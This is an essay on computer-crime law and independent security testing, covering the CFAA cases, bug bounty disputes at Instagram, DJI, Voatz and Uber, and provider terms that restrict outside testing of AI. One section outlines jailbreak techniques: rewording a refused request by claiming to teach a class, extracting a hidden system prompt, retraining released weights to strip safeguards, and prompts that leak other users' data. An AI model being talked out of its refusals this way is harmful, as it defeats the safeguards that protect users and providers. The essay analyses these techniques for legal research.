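The Supreme Court took up the CFAA the following year in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. Van Buren had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then set up a sting. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law enforcement database, supposedly to check whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login.

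He had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by breaking this rule. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3 on June 3, 2021. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relies heavily on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that "so" refers to a way of obtaining information. The government argued that it covers every circumstance of the search, including its purpose. Barrett held that it refers to the only method the definition has already mentioned, using a computer that one may access.

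Barrett illustrated the difference with two folders. An employee who may open Folder Y commits no CFAA crime by taking a file from it for a bad reason, such as preparing to join a competitor, but an employee who has no access to Folder X commits a crime by getting into it, even for a good reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot access a system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren could access license-plate records, so he did not violate the CFAA by retrieving them for an improper purpose.

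The rest of the statute supported Barrett's reading. The definitions of "damage" and "loss" in civil cases concern technological harm such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search caused no such harm to the database. Barrett also noted that a department could forbid either using a database for private purposes or using information from the database for private purposes. Under the government's theory, only breaking the first rule would be a crime, although an employer might see little difference between the two. The government's reading would also have made it a crime to send personal email at work or embellish an online dating profile.

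Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that people are "entitled" to do something only when the proper grounds for doing it exist. For example, a parking valet who holds a customer's keys may park the car but may not take it for a joyride. Thomas was also unpersuaded by the warning about dating profiles, because federal law already criminalizes many trivial acts.

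Thomas's reading is closer to how people talk. Most would say that Van Buren went beyond what he had permission to do, and Barrett conceded that the dissent might have a point if the statute had used the phrase "exceeds authorized access" without defining it. But the valet example also shows a problem with Thomas's approach. A valet knows why he has the keys, while a website's user may have accepted forty pages of conditions, each of which could, on this view, limit what the user is entitled to see.

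*Van Buren* did not fully settle whether breaking a website's terms can be a crime under the CFAA. In footnote 8, the Court left open whether authorization depends only on technical barriers or also on limits in contracts and policies. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, called the decision a major victory for the narrow reading he favors but acknowledged that it "doesn't answer everything". He has suggested that the Court may have needed the footnote to hold six votes together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also favors a narrow reading, argues that the rest of the opinion makes it hard for a company to create a crime by drafting its terms cleverly.

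EFF's argument is stronger, at least for most terms. Even if a contract can close a gate, it would have to block access to a system or part of one, since the Court rejected limits based on purpose. "Customers may not open the billing archive" might qualify even if the archive has no technical barrier. "Customers may not use this service to develop competing products" restricts only what people do with something they can already access. Most rules in AI usage policies are of this second type. A clause that bars a suspended user from the whole service is different, because it restricts access itself.

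### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the department's press release, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and researchers must use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or service safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the system's owner, even if they call it research.

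Under the policy, prosecutors also should not bring charges solely for a breach of website terms. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, as Wilson and Mislove had proposed. The law firm Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) describes the change more cautiously, as a decision not to prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeded a contractual permission.

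This is a clearer commitment than the one Lynch gave in the *Sandvig* case, but it is still a promise about how officials will use their discretion. The department can withdraw it without asking Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. Bates had refused to rely on the department's earlier assurances for a similar reason, quoting a Supreme Court opinion which held that the Constitution does not leave people "at the mercy of noblesse oblige".

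The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer-crime laws and prosecutors, and the case against Coalfire's testers never involved a federal charge. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, so the legal news site JD Supra warns that researchers cannot treat the policy as a firm assurance against liability.

A private plaintiff has to show a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year. *Van Buren* helps defendants because it links loss to technological harm, and a carefully run test may cause none. But companies also spend money investigating what a tester did and repairing the flaw. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines whether an owner can count the cost of fixing a reported flaw as a loss under the CFAA. If so, a researcher who reports a serious flaw may face a larger claim than one who reports a trivial one.

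The policy protects work on security flaws. That plainly includes testing whether a chatbot leaks its customers' files, but less obviously includes studying racial bias in a chatbot's hiring advice. The ban on charges over terms of service partly fills this gap, because it applies regardless of what the researcher was looking for.

### What companies can still do under contract law

hiQ Labs was a small company that sold employers analyses of their staff, based on public LinkedIn profiles that it collected with automated software. This practice, called scraping, breached LinkedIn's terms. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter in 2017 telling it to stop, and hiQ went to court to keep its access.

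In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that hiQ's scraping probably did not violate the CFAA, even though LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter objecting to it. Sacharoff, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, called the ruling a "bombshell" because courts had until then only tentatively considered a test based on technical barriers. Anyone could view the profiles without a password, so there was no technical barrier, and LinkedIn's letter did not create one. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion.

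hiQ had won the argument about hacking, but it lost the case. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors set up fake profiles, although he left some of its defenses for trial. The companies settled the next month with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against hiQ. In that agreement hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA for its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. This sits uneasily with *Sandvig*, but no judge ruled on the point, and a company that has run out of money may agree to terms that it could have beaten.

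*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* concerns whether a company can use the same kind of contract claim against public-interest research. The Center (CCDH) is a nonprofit that published reports on hate speech on X, formerly Twitter. X sued in 2023, claiming that CCDH had breached its terms by scraping posts, and sought compensation for millions of dollars in advertising it lost when advertisers reacted to the research. Nayar, writing for EFF, notes that X also brought a claim under the CFAA.

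The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024). The court viewed the contract claim as an attempt to recover money for damage to X's reputation. Advertisers had left because of what the center's reports said. A company that wants compensation for that normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false, but X had not claimed they were false.

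X appealed. In its reply brief, summarized in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X called its suit a "vanilla" contract claim that the judge had wrongly converted into a defamation case. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sets out the opposing argument in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute and its allies say courts should refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce terms of service that would shut down research in the public interest.

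The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled by early October. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that one judge questioned X's theory of damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions at a hearing only roughly predict how the court will rule.

A win for CCDH on damages would give researchers only limited protection. It would stop a company from recovering damages from them for the effect of accurate findings, which is the largest and most frightening part of a claim like X's. But a company could still sue over the cost of the scraping itself or ask a court to order a researcher to stop. Only the public-policy argument would take away those options, and to accept it, judges would also have to decide which research is valuable enough to excuse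 breaking a contract. A loss for CCDH would revive the case without deciding who wins it.

### Three acts against an AI model

None of these cases involved a chatbot. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar start from a 2024 complaint by Longpre and colleagues that nobody can be sure how the CFAA applies to services like ChatGPT. Its application is uncertain, but much more so for some kinds of testing than for others.

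If a researcher logs in to her own paid account and jailbreaks a company's AI model, her access is authorized, since the company gave her the account. To convict her of exceeding that authorization, a prosecutor would have to show that she entered an area of the computer that was closed to her.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat talking a model out of a refusal as hacking. In its example, a model refuses to write a password-cracking tool but complies when the user claims to be teaching a cybersecurity class. The user has got around a weak safeguard by rewording the request, without breaking through a code restriction or faking a password.

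A company might reply that its refusal mechanism is code and that the researcher defeated it. Under Kerr's test this isn't enough, because an ordinary safety filter examines the request and not the person making it, so the same customer can be refused or answered depending on the wording. The company's argument is stronger if it offers a capability only to customers whose identity it has checked. Using a jailbreak to get that capability from an ordinary account starts to resemble bypassing a password. The argument is also stronger if the researcher extracts something the company already had and kept hidden, such as a confidential system prompt, because that looks more like a file in Folder X than a newly written answer does.

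Downloading a model is even safer. When a researcher retrains a model with released weights to remove its safeguards, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that the developer had already handed over the entire model. If the researcher works on her own computer, she doesn't access anyone else's.

**A new account after a ban.** Now suppose the company notices the jailbreaks, closes the researcher's account and tells her in writing that she may no longer use the service. She signs up again with a different email address and continues with the same prompts.

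*Sandvig* partly supports her, because anyone can open an account and giving false details on a sign-up page did not count as bypassing a gate. But no site had excluded the people in that case. Bates quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had ordered it to stop. That court held that breaking a site's terms is not by itself a CFAA violation, but that a person can violate the Act once the owner has explicitly revoked permission. hiQ escaped a similar argument because LinkedIn's public pages needed no permission, whereas a chatbot behind a login does.

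Borrowing a colleague's account after a ban would be worse. *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses the Ninth Circuit's decision to uphold the conviction of a former employee who used another employee's password to get into his old firm's computers. The researcher's situation would be similar, even if the colleague agreed.

The Justice Department's policy treats revoked permission similarly. Once a person has received and understood a clear written order to stay out, prosecutors may treat later access as unauthorized. The protection for good-faith research may still apply, but the researcher then has to rely on it. An automated suspension notice that gives no reason is weaker evidence that she knew the company meant to exclude her personally and permanently.

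A company probably cannot make jailbreaking a crime by forbidding it in its terms, but it may be able to get nearly the same effect by sending a researcher a letter that bans her, without having to show that she did anything harmful. Many of the flaws that outsiders look for take repeated testing to confirm, including another round after the developer claims to have fixed them, and a ban makes that later round legally dangerous.

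**Reaching another user's data.** Finally, suppose the researcher finds a prompt that makes an AI assistant retrieve a stranger's conversation or uploaded documents. Her account is valid, but the stranger's data is in an area of the system that is off limits to her, so this case comes closest to what *Van Buren* describes as exceeding authorized access. The Justice Department gives reading other users' email as an example of what it still intends to prosecute.

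A tester has a defense if the data appeared without her seeking it. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and a customer who asks an innocent question and gets somebody else's invoice did not intend to access it. The defense weakens if the tester repeats the prompt to see how much more comes out. The company's approval afterward would not help her, because the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) that an owner cannot authorize an intrusion retroactively.

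As a precaution, testers usually open two accounts, put harmless documents in one and try to reach them from the other. This can show, without exposing a real person's data, that one customer can reach another's documents. It is also good evidence that the tester designed the work to avoid harm. The test can't show how much real data the flaw exposes, so the company has to find that out itself or give somebody permission to look.

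Testers increasingly use AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, for this work. Techdirt reported in August 2026 on a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not the agent, is the one who accesses a computer under the CFAA. A tester therefore can't assume that the software will be held responsible if it opens someone's files without authorization. According to Techdirt, the harder problem is determining which person is responsible.

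### Research defenses in Belgium, Portugal and the United Kingdom

Some countries protect researchers by statute, which a defendant can rely on in court. Belgium introduced such protection in February 2023 and kept it in its cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024. Outsiders may look for vulnerabilities in an organization's systems without its consent if they don't intend to defraud or harm and do only what is needed to confirm a flaw. They must send a first report to the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the center's agreement. Testing the systems of some public bodies, including the intelligence services, requires prior consent.

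Portugal added a defense to its cybercrime law in December 2025, through Decree-Law 125/2025. It covers people who look for existing flaws in order to improve security and who seek no payment beyond their normal professional earnings. They must immediately report what they find. The decree rules out several techniques, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and taking a service offline. Testers must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

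These laws address the problem in *Sandvig* more directly than the American policy does, because whether the tester is a criminal doesn't depend on the owner's objection. But they also restrict testers' methods and what they can publish. A Belgian researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a dangerous flaw cannot simply warn the public and keep the defense. Portugal's ban on phishing excludes one of the most common ways real attackers get in, so an independent tester still needs the owner's consent to test whether staff would fall for it.

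The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 offers much less. It criminalizes using a computer with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorized, and Parliament included no defense for research in the public interest. A good motive could persuade prosecutors not to bring a case, but it was not a legal defense. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Testers could rely on such a defense in court only once Parliament had passed it and it had come into force.

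All three countries treat the matter as one of computer security, which limits how much their approach can help AI research. The Belgian and Portuguese defenses protect a search for vulnerabilities, a term that easily covers a prompt that exposes customer records but may not cover one that draws out racist job references. Neither defense stops an AI company from closing the researcher's account, and an American court would not have to apply either one to a test of a server in the United States.

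## Bug bounties and disputes over scope

A bug bounty's published rules should give outside testers the company's consent before they start, which would remove much of their uncertainty under computer-crime laws. This works well when a tester finds one flaw in a listed product, reports it and collects a reward, but badly when the rules don't cover what the tester does next, or when the company writes or changes them after the test. *Hacking the Law* (Elazari, 2018) surveyed bounty terms and found that companies and bounty platforms sometimes shifted the legal risk onto hackers instead of authorizing their access.

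In the disputes at Instagram, DJI and Uber, someone used cloud storage keys that the company's staff had left in code or configuration files. One man was offered $30,000 after doing this, and another was convicted of a crime.

### Instagram: how far to go after the first flaw

In October 2015 Wesley Wineberg found a way to run his own code on an Instagram server and reported it to Facebook, Instagram's owner. He worked on contract for the security company Synack but did this research in his free time. Facebook offered him $2,500, according to Sophos (2015), although he was not the first to report that bug.

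While he waited for Facebook's reply, Wineberg kept looking and found keys in the server's configuration files that opened Instagram's storage on Amazon's cloud. International Business Times reported that he used them to look through 82 "buckets", as Amazon calls its storage units. *Facebook, Researcher Spar Over Instagram Flaw Disclosure*, a post by the user msm1267 on the technology forum Slashdot, listed what Wineberg could reach, including Instagram's source code, the private keys for its website, and the keys for signing login cookies and the company's phone apps. An intruder with the signing keys might forge logins or pass off a doctored app as the real one.

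Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, called everything up to the $2,500 offer "appropriate, ethical, and in the scope of our program", but he objected to what Wineberg had copied. "Intentional exfiltration of data is not authorized by our bug bounty program," he wrote, adding that the exfiltration did not help Facebook understand the underlying problem. Stamos also argued, in a passage eWeek quoted, that a storage key is working as intended when it opens storage, and that this is not in itself a flaw. Facebook refused to pay for the later reports.

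Wineberg maintained that he had stayed within the requirements of Facebook's program. It is hard to establish whether the 2015 rules required him to stop, and Stamos's wording doesn't settle the question, because not authorizing an act is different from prohibiting it. Wineberg went too far as soon as he tried the keys if a bounty permits only what it names, but if it permits whatever it doesn't forbid, Facebook needed a rule against going further. Microsoft's current rules avoid this ambiguity by banning any further use of a flaw once a researcher has demonstrated it.

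A rule like Microsoft's can delay repairs, as this case suggests. If Wineberg had stopped at the first flaw, Facebook would still have known that outsiders could take over one server, and its engineers could have checked and replaced every key on that machine, as a careful company does after a break-in. But the access stayed open for over a month, according to Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015), and Facebook replaced the keys only later. The disputed report therefore seems to have prompted a repair that the first one did not. Wineberg also worried that somebody else had found the same route. At least one other person had found the bug that opened it, though Facebook said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

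None of this required the researcher to download much. He could have reported the keys when he found them and asked whether he could try them, or listed the buckets without copying their contents. Either approach would have shown Facebook most of the danger, though asking first would have meant waiting for an answer while the keys still worked.

The two men also disagreed about a phone call. Stamos thought Wineberg was acting for Synack, so he called its chief executive, Jay Kaplan. According to Wineberg's account in Security Affairs' *Instagram hacked! Hacker compromised the entire platform*, Stamos said he would rather not involve Facebook's lawyers but was unsure whether he had to go to the police. Stamos denied threatening legal action or asking Synack to fire anyone, and said he had wanted to keep the matter away from lawyers. The two versions are fairly close, and a contractor whose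 client gets a call like that may well hear a threat, whatever the caller intended. Facebook also denied forbidding Wineberg to publish, and told SecurityWeek that it had asked him only to keep the non-public data to himself.

### DJI: legal terms that arrived after the work

The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a bug bounty in late August 2017, shortly after the US Army had raised doubts about its products. Rewards ranged from $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). But SecurityWeek reported that DJI had not made clear which of its systems were in scope, so testers had to guess where they were allowed to look.

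Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, wrote to DJI four days after the launch. The company had exposed private keys for its web domains and cloud storage in code posted on GitHub. Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) reports that the keys gave him access to flight logs, some from accounts linked to government and military domains, and to customers' images of their passports and driver's licenses. By Finisterre's account, DJI gave him conflicting answers about whether the discovery qualified for a reward. He sent a 31-page report, and DJI offered him the top reward.

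He then received the contract he would have to sign to collect the bounty. According to Gizmodo Australia, he wrote in his 18-page account that the contract gave researchers no protection. Four lawyers warned him about it, and he called it "likely crafted in bad faith to silence anyone that signed it", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Man Finds DJI Customer Data Exposed, Gets Threat and Rejects $30K Bounty* (2017). Getting terms he could sign would have cost him several thousand dollars in legal fees. Meanwhile, DJI's lawyers sent a letter that mentioned the CFAA, which he read as a threat. In November he gave up the $30,000 and published his findings.

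DJI accused Finisterre of accessing sensitive information without authorization. *DJI Data Security Debacle Ensues from Bug Bounty Program* (Lillian, 2017) notes that the company's statement called him a hacker. Most of the detail about the negotiations comes from Finisterre, who had good reason to be angry, so his account of what DJI promised deserves some caution. A company can also reasonably ask for written assurances before paying a stranger who has its customers' passports on his computer.

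DJI's timing is harder to defend. A hired testing firm settles confidentiality and liability before testing begins. DJI raised them with Finisterre after he had opened the data, when refusing meant losing the money and still having no protection from a lawsuit. His legal position depended on whether DJI had told him the servers were in scope before or after he used the keys, which the contract could not change. If DJI had told him before, he had permission and the contract only concerned payment and publicity; otherwise, he had relied on a program that did not state what it covered.

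### Voatz: a student's test and a rewritten policy

Some West Virginia voters used a phone app made by Voatz, a Boston company, in the 2018 midterm elections. It was the first internet voting app used in a US federal election. That year someone at the University of Michigan tested the app while it was running, and Voatz treated this as an attack and reported it. In late 2019 a federal prosecutor in West Virginia announced that the FBI was investigating "an unsuccessful attempted intrusion", which CoinDesk (2020) linked to one or more students in a University of Michigan course.

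Voatz denies that it ever reported a researcher to the FBI, and that may be literally true. *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief*, an open letter from critics of the company (Cable, Langevin and colleagues, 2020), states that Voatz went to state authorities, who presumably passed the matter on. The signatories included HackerOne, the bounty platform that had hosted Voatz's program.

At the time of the test, that program had a safe harbor clause. Voatz would treat anything a tester did in keeping with the policy as "authorized conduct" and would not take legal action over it. Voatz later told the Supreme Court that the students had not sought prior authorization, privately or through the bounty. Cable and colleagues replied that the program was public and nobody needed to ask first. They also wrote that Voatz changed the safe harbor shortly after the news broke, so that it excluded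 what the student had done. By February 2020 the policy stated that the company could not "guarantee safe harbor" to anyone who accessed its live election systems.

Voatz had a sound reason to keep strangers off those systems. While people are voting, a company can't tell a student from a foreign intelligence service, and a mistake might deprive somebody of a vote. Voatz should have stated that reason in its policy before the election. The later change to the policy suggests that the earlier text had not clearly ruled out the student's test, though a company may also tighten wording it thought was already clear.

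HackerOne removed Voatz from its platform in March 2020. CyberScoop reported that this was the first time in eight years that HackerOne had expelled anyone, and that it cited the company's hostility to researchers. But Voatz told SearchSecurity that the arrangement had become too taxing for both sides and that they had paused it.

### MIT's rebuilt voting server

In early 2020 Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to examine the same app. *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, their paper, mentions the FBI's investigation of the Michigan researcher and explains that testing a running election server would have raised "unacceptable legal and ethical concerns". They therefore built a replacement for Voatz's servers and never connected to the real ones.

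The researchers took the version of the Android app available in Google's store on January 1, 2020, and turned it back into readable code. From that code they worked out which messages the app sent and which replies it expected, then wrote a server of about 1,200 lines to supply the replies. They redirected two phones to this server, which required switching off some of the app's protections, including its malware detection. They kept those changes to a minimum. They then registered a voter and held a mock election.

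Their most direct findings concern the phone. Someone with full control of a voter's phone could disable the malware detection with four lines of code, then submit a different vote while the screen showed the voter's own choice. The app protected its stored data, including past votes, with an eight-digit PIN that the researchers showed an ordinary laptop could guess in about two days.

The other findings concern the link between the phone and Voatz. The company advertised that votes were protected by a blockchain, a shared record meant to be very hard to alter. But the app did not sign the vote or check that it had reached any such record, so whoever controlled the server that received the votes could read or change them before they were recorded. An eavesdropper watching only the network traffic could potentially work out how someone had voted.

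Voatz rejected the whole study. It objected that the researchers had tested an app that was at least 27 versions out of date and had never been used in an election. It also said they had never registered on the real system, passed its identity checks or submitted a vote, but had "fabricated an imagined version of the Voatz servers" and made false assumptions about how the parts worked together. In the company's view, they should have tested the latest version through its public bounty, as nearly 100 others had.

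Voatz's complaint that the researchers tested an old version is odd. The researchers wrote that they had used the newest version in the store on January 1, and they published in February. Unless one side is mistaken, or Voatz was counting versions it never put in the store, the company must have released a new version about every two days.

The complaint about the server has more substance, because the researchers could not see how it worked. They acknowledged, for example, that they could not confirm whether the firm that checked voters' identities also reported to Voatz directly. They filled such gaps with assumptions in Voatz's favor, such as that every message ended up in a secure and unchangeable blockchain. The findings about the phone hardly depend on the server, since malicious software can change a vote before it leaves the device. Voatz (2020) later explained that staff manually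 verified every pilot voter's identity before activating a ballot, which would help against an impostor but not against malware on a genuine voter's phone.

The best evidence on who was right comes from Trail of Bits, which Voatz had hired to audit its system. In March 2020 the firm confirmed the vulnerabilities that MIT had reported. Trail of Bits later signed the open letter against Voatz, so it was not neutral by September, but in March it was contradicting a paying client. *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (Trail of Bits, 2020) adds that four earlier security assessments had failed to settle the public's doubts. According to the advocacy group Free Speech For People (2020), the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also found the MIT research credible and put the researchers in touch with Voatz. Voatz went on to dispute both MIT's work and its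 own auditors' confirmation.

Voatz wanted evidence that an outsider could gather only by taking a serious legal risk. The FBI had investigated after the Michigan student tested the live system. The MIT team stayed off the live system, and Voatz cited that as proof that they knew nothing. Voatz then called the MIT research "unauthorized" as well, in its Supreme Court brief in *Van Buren*. Cable and colleagues answered that the team had needed no authorization, because it never accessed a Voatz computer and a 2018 copyright exemption for security research covered taking the app apart.

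The MIT researchers chose their method only partly because of the law. Even with complete immunity, they should not have attacked a server that might have been collecting real votes. Voatz could have met both concerns by giving them a separate copy of the server and written permission to attack it. The bug bounty Voatz recommended partly addressed these concerns, but the company had already reported one tester and changed the safe harbor afterwards, so the MIT team had little reason to trust its terms.

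### Uber: permission given after a theft

The Uber case went the other way. There the company tried to give permission after the event to people who had plainly had none.

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account and found keys to its cloud storage, which they used to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was still investigating Uber over a similar theft in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, did not tell the FTC about the new breach. He and his staff traced the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty. In return the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as vulnerability research. They signed first with false names and later with their real ones.

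In 2017, a new chief executive discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. One of the hackers pleaded guilty to a CFAA violation in 2019. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of knowingly concealing someone else's felony.

Sullivan was charged with misprision, or concealing a felony, so the hackers had to have committed one. Under the CFAA, that depended on whether they had accessed Uber's computers without authorization. In the *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024), his lawyers argued that the CFAA lets a computer's owner decide when and on what terms to authorize access. They said Uber had authorized the hackers' access through the bounty agreement, and that no rule required it to do so beforehand. According to the Daily Journal, one of the lawyers told the judges that security teams at the time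 considered a tester authorized once a bounty agreement was in place, and that prosecutors had never charged anyone after such an agreement.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Judge McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, began with the wording of the statute, which punishes someone who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Because the verb is in the present tense, a court has to ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had also asked whether the owner had given or withdrawn permission by the time the person used the computer. Nobody claimed that Uber had authorized these hackers beforehand. Their crime therefore "could not be laundered through an NDA", because it was complete when they took the data.

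McKeown's second argument matters more to honest testers. A company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it that way, so a researcher who tested with permission yesterday might become a criminal today because the company had changed its bounty terms. She thought this uncertainty could deter people from taking part in bounties. Retroactive changes would also help extortionists, who could steal data and then demand both a ransom and a rule change that made the theft legal.

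Sullivan also claimed that he had honestly believed the agreement made the access lawful. McKeown found little to support this. Sullivan had known at the time that the access was unauthorized, and a year later he still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive. She also noted that an agreement meant to authorize the hackers' conduct would have described it accurately, but this one did not mention that they had downloaded data.

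Sullivan's handling of the breach is easier to defend than his legal theory. Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) quotes the trial judge, who sentenced him to probation, as calling the bounty payment "a very successful effort" that had kept the stolen data from spreading. Such a payment can protect customers without changing whether the break-in was a crime. The petition asked the Supreme Court to consider only the instructions on the obstruction charge. The justices declined to take the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, June 29, 2026), so they never considered retroactive authorization, and the Ninth Circuit's rule stands in the western states.

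That rule would have helped the Michigan student if Voatz's original safe harbor covered the test. Voatz could change its policy for the next tester, but the change could not make a permitted test unauthorized. Courts in Michigan or West Virginia would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, though McKeown's reasoning applies equally well there. The rule would be less helpful to a tester in Wineberg's position. If his use of the storage keys was outside Facebook's permission, a friendly letter or a larger reward afterwards could not have made it authorized. Prosecutors also could have brought charges without a complaint from Facebook.

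An organization that wants to protect people who stray slightly out of scope therefore has to write that protection into its policy in advance. Stanford University does this in the bug bounty for its websites. It pays nothing for flaws in systems outside the listed scope, but it accepts the reports and extends the same safe harbor to anyone who reports them responsibly. GitHub tells researchers to ask before doing anything that might exceed its policy, and warns them that its safe harbor cannot bind other companies.

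Even a well-drafted bounty leaves some legal doubt. McKeown expressly did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize qualified researchers to access protected computers, because nobody in the Uber case claimed prior permission. Her opinion is most naturally read as implying that it can, since she focuses on permission at the moment of access and worries about companies withdrawing it later. But a tester in the Ninth Circuit who relies on a bounty depends on that inference, and on the company having put the limits of permitted testing in writing.

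## How AI providers' terms restrict outside testing

Bug bounties give testers at least some published permission, but most outside testers of commercial AI models have only a customer account, whose terms forbid much of what they do. Researchers still publish a great deal of forbidden testing, often without visible reprisal. Even a provider that rarely enforces its terms can limit what outsiders learn, because it controls the account, the model and the records of the model's outputs.

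### What the owner of a hosted model controls

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it prompts over the internet. Longpre and colleagues contrast this with older services such as search engines, which anyone can use without an account, and social networks, many of which have public posts. Leading AI models generally require an account, and their answers are private. A researcher therefore can't collect ChatGPT's answers to other people the way hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles. She has to prompt the model herself, under her own login, and the provider can keep a record of every prompt.

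The provider can also change or withdraw the model in the middle of a study, which makes results hard to repeat. Refusals are hard to interpret because a customer can't easily tell whether a separate filter caught the prompt, the model declined to answer, or the website cut the answer off. An attacker would need a different method to get past each of these.

### Midjourney's bans on Reid Southen

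Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*. In December 2023 he was trying out the newest version of Midjourney, a subscription image generator, when it produced a picture very close to a still from *Joker*. He got similar results for other films and posted examples on X. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted his history the same day.

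Marcus and Southen then began testing together. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024, describes how they gradually removed the hints from their prompts. Southen had started by naming films, and Midjourney returned near copies of their shots. Because a company could reply that he had asked for them, the pair described characters without naming them or their films, and still got Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. They then got whole film frames without mentioning any film, using only the word "screencap" and routine settings.

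In two weeks, Marcus and Southen found hundreds of examples of recognizable characters from films and games. The prompts that named no character or work are the most troubling, because they suggest that a customer could copy a studio's work without meaning to. Like the examples of copied text that Marcus and Southen call "existence proofs", the pictures show that copying can occur but not how often.

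Southen had to keep paying for new accounts to get these results. Midjourney banned him again after he opened a new account and reported more findings. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too. It did not refund his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues write that such suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to start again. Losing the record of prompts and outputs may hurt a tester more than losing the money, since other people need that record to check the work.

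Each time Southen returned after a ban, he also increased his legal risk under the CFAA. Midjourney gave him no warning or justification, but by the time he opened his last account, he almost certainly knew that it did not want him as a user.

Marcus called Midjourney's first ban of Southen retaliation and took it as a sign of guilt. The timing supports him, but an image service also has reason to stop any customer who publicly generates images that film studios might sue over, as Southen did. Midjourney gave no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the images or to the publicity.

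Just before Christmas, Midjourney appears to have added a rule against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with penalties including legal action and a permanent ban. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if customers knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

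The word "try" makes the new rule awkward for testers. A customer who types "screencap" out of curiosity and gets a frame from a film has not tried to infringe anything. A tester who types it 50 times to find out which films the model reproduces has arguably tried to, even though she wants to warn people about the problem.

### OpenAI's claim that the New York Times hacked its products

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for using its articles to build their AI products. The newspaper attached Exhibit J, which contains 100 examples of GPT-4 producing several paragraphs of Times text, to show that the models had memorized its journalism.

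OpenAI (2024) asked the court in February 2024 to dismiss parts of the case, writing that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products." According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. OpenAI said the person also had to feed the model portions of the articles the newspaper wanted it to reproduce. It added that nearly all of these passages already appeared on several public websites, and that normal people do not use its products this way.

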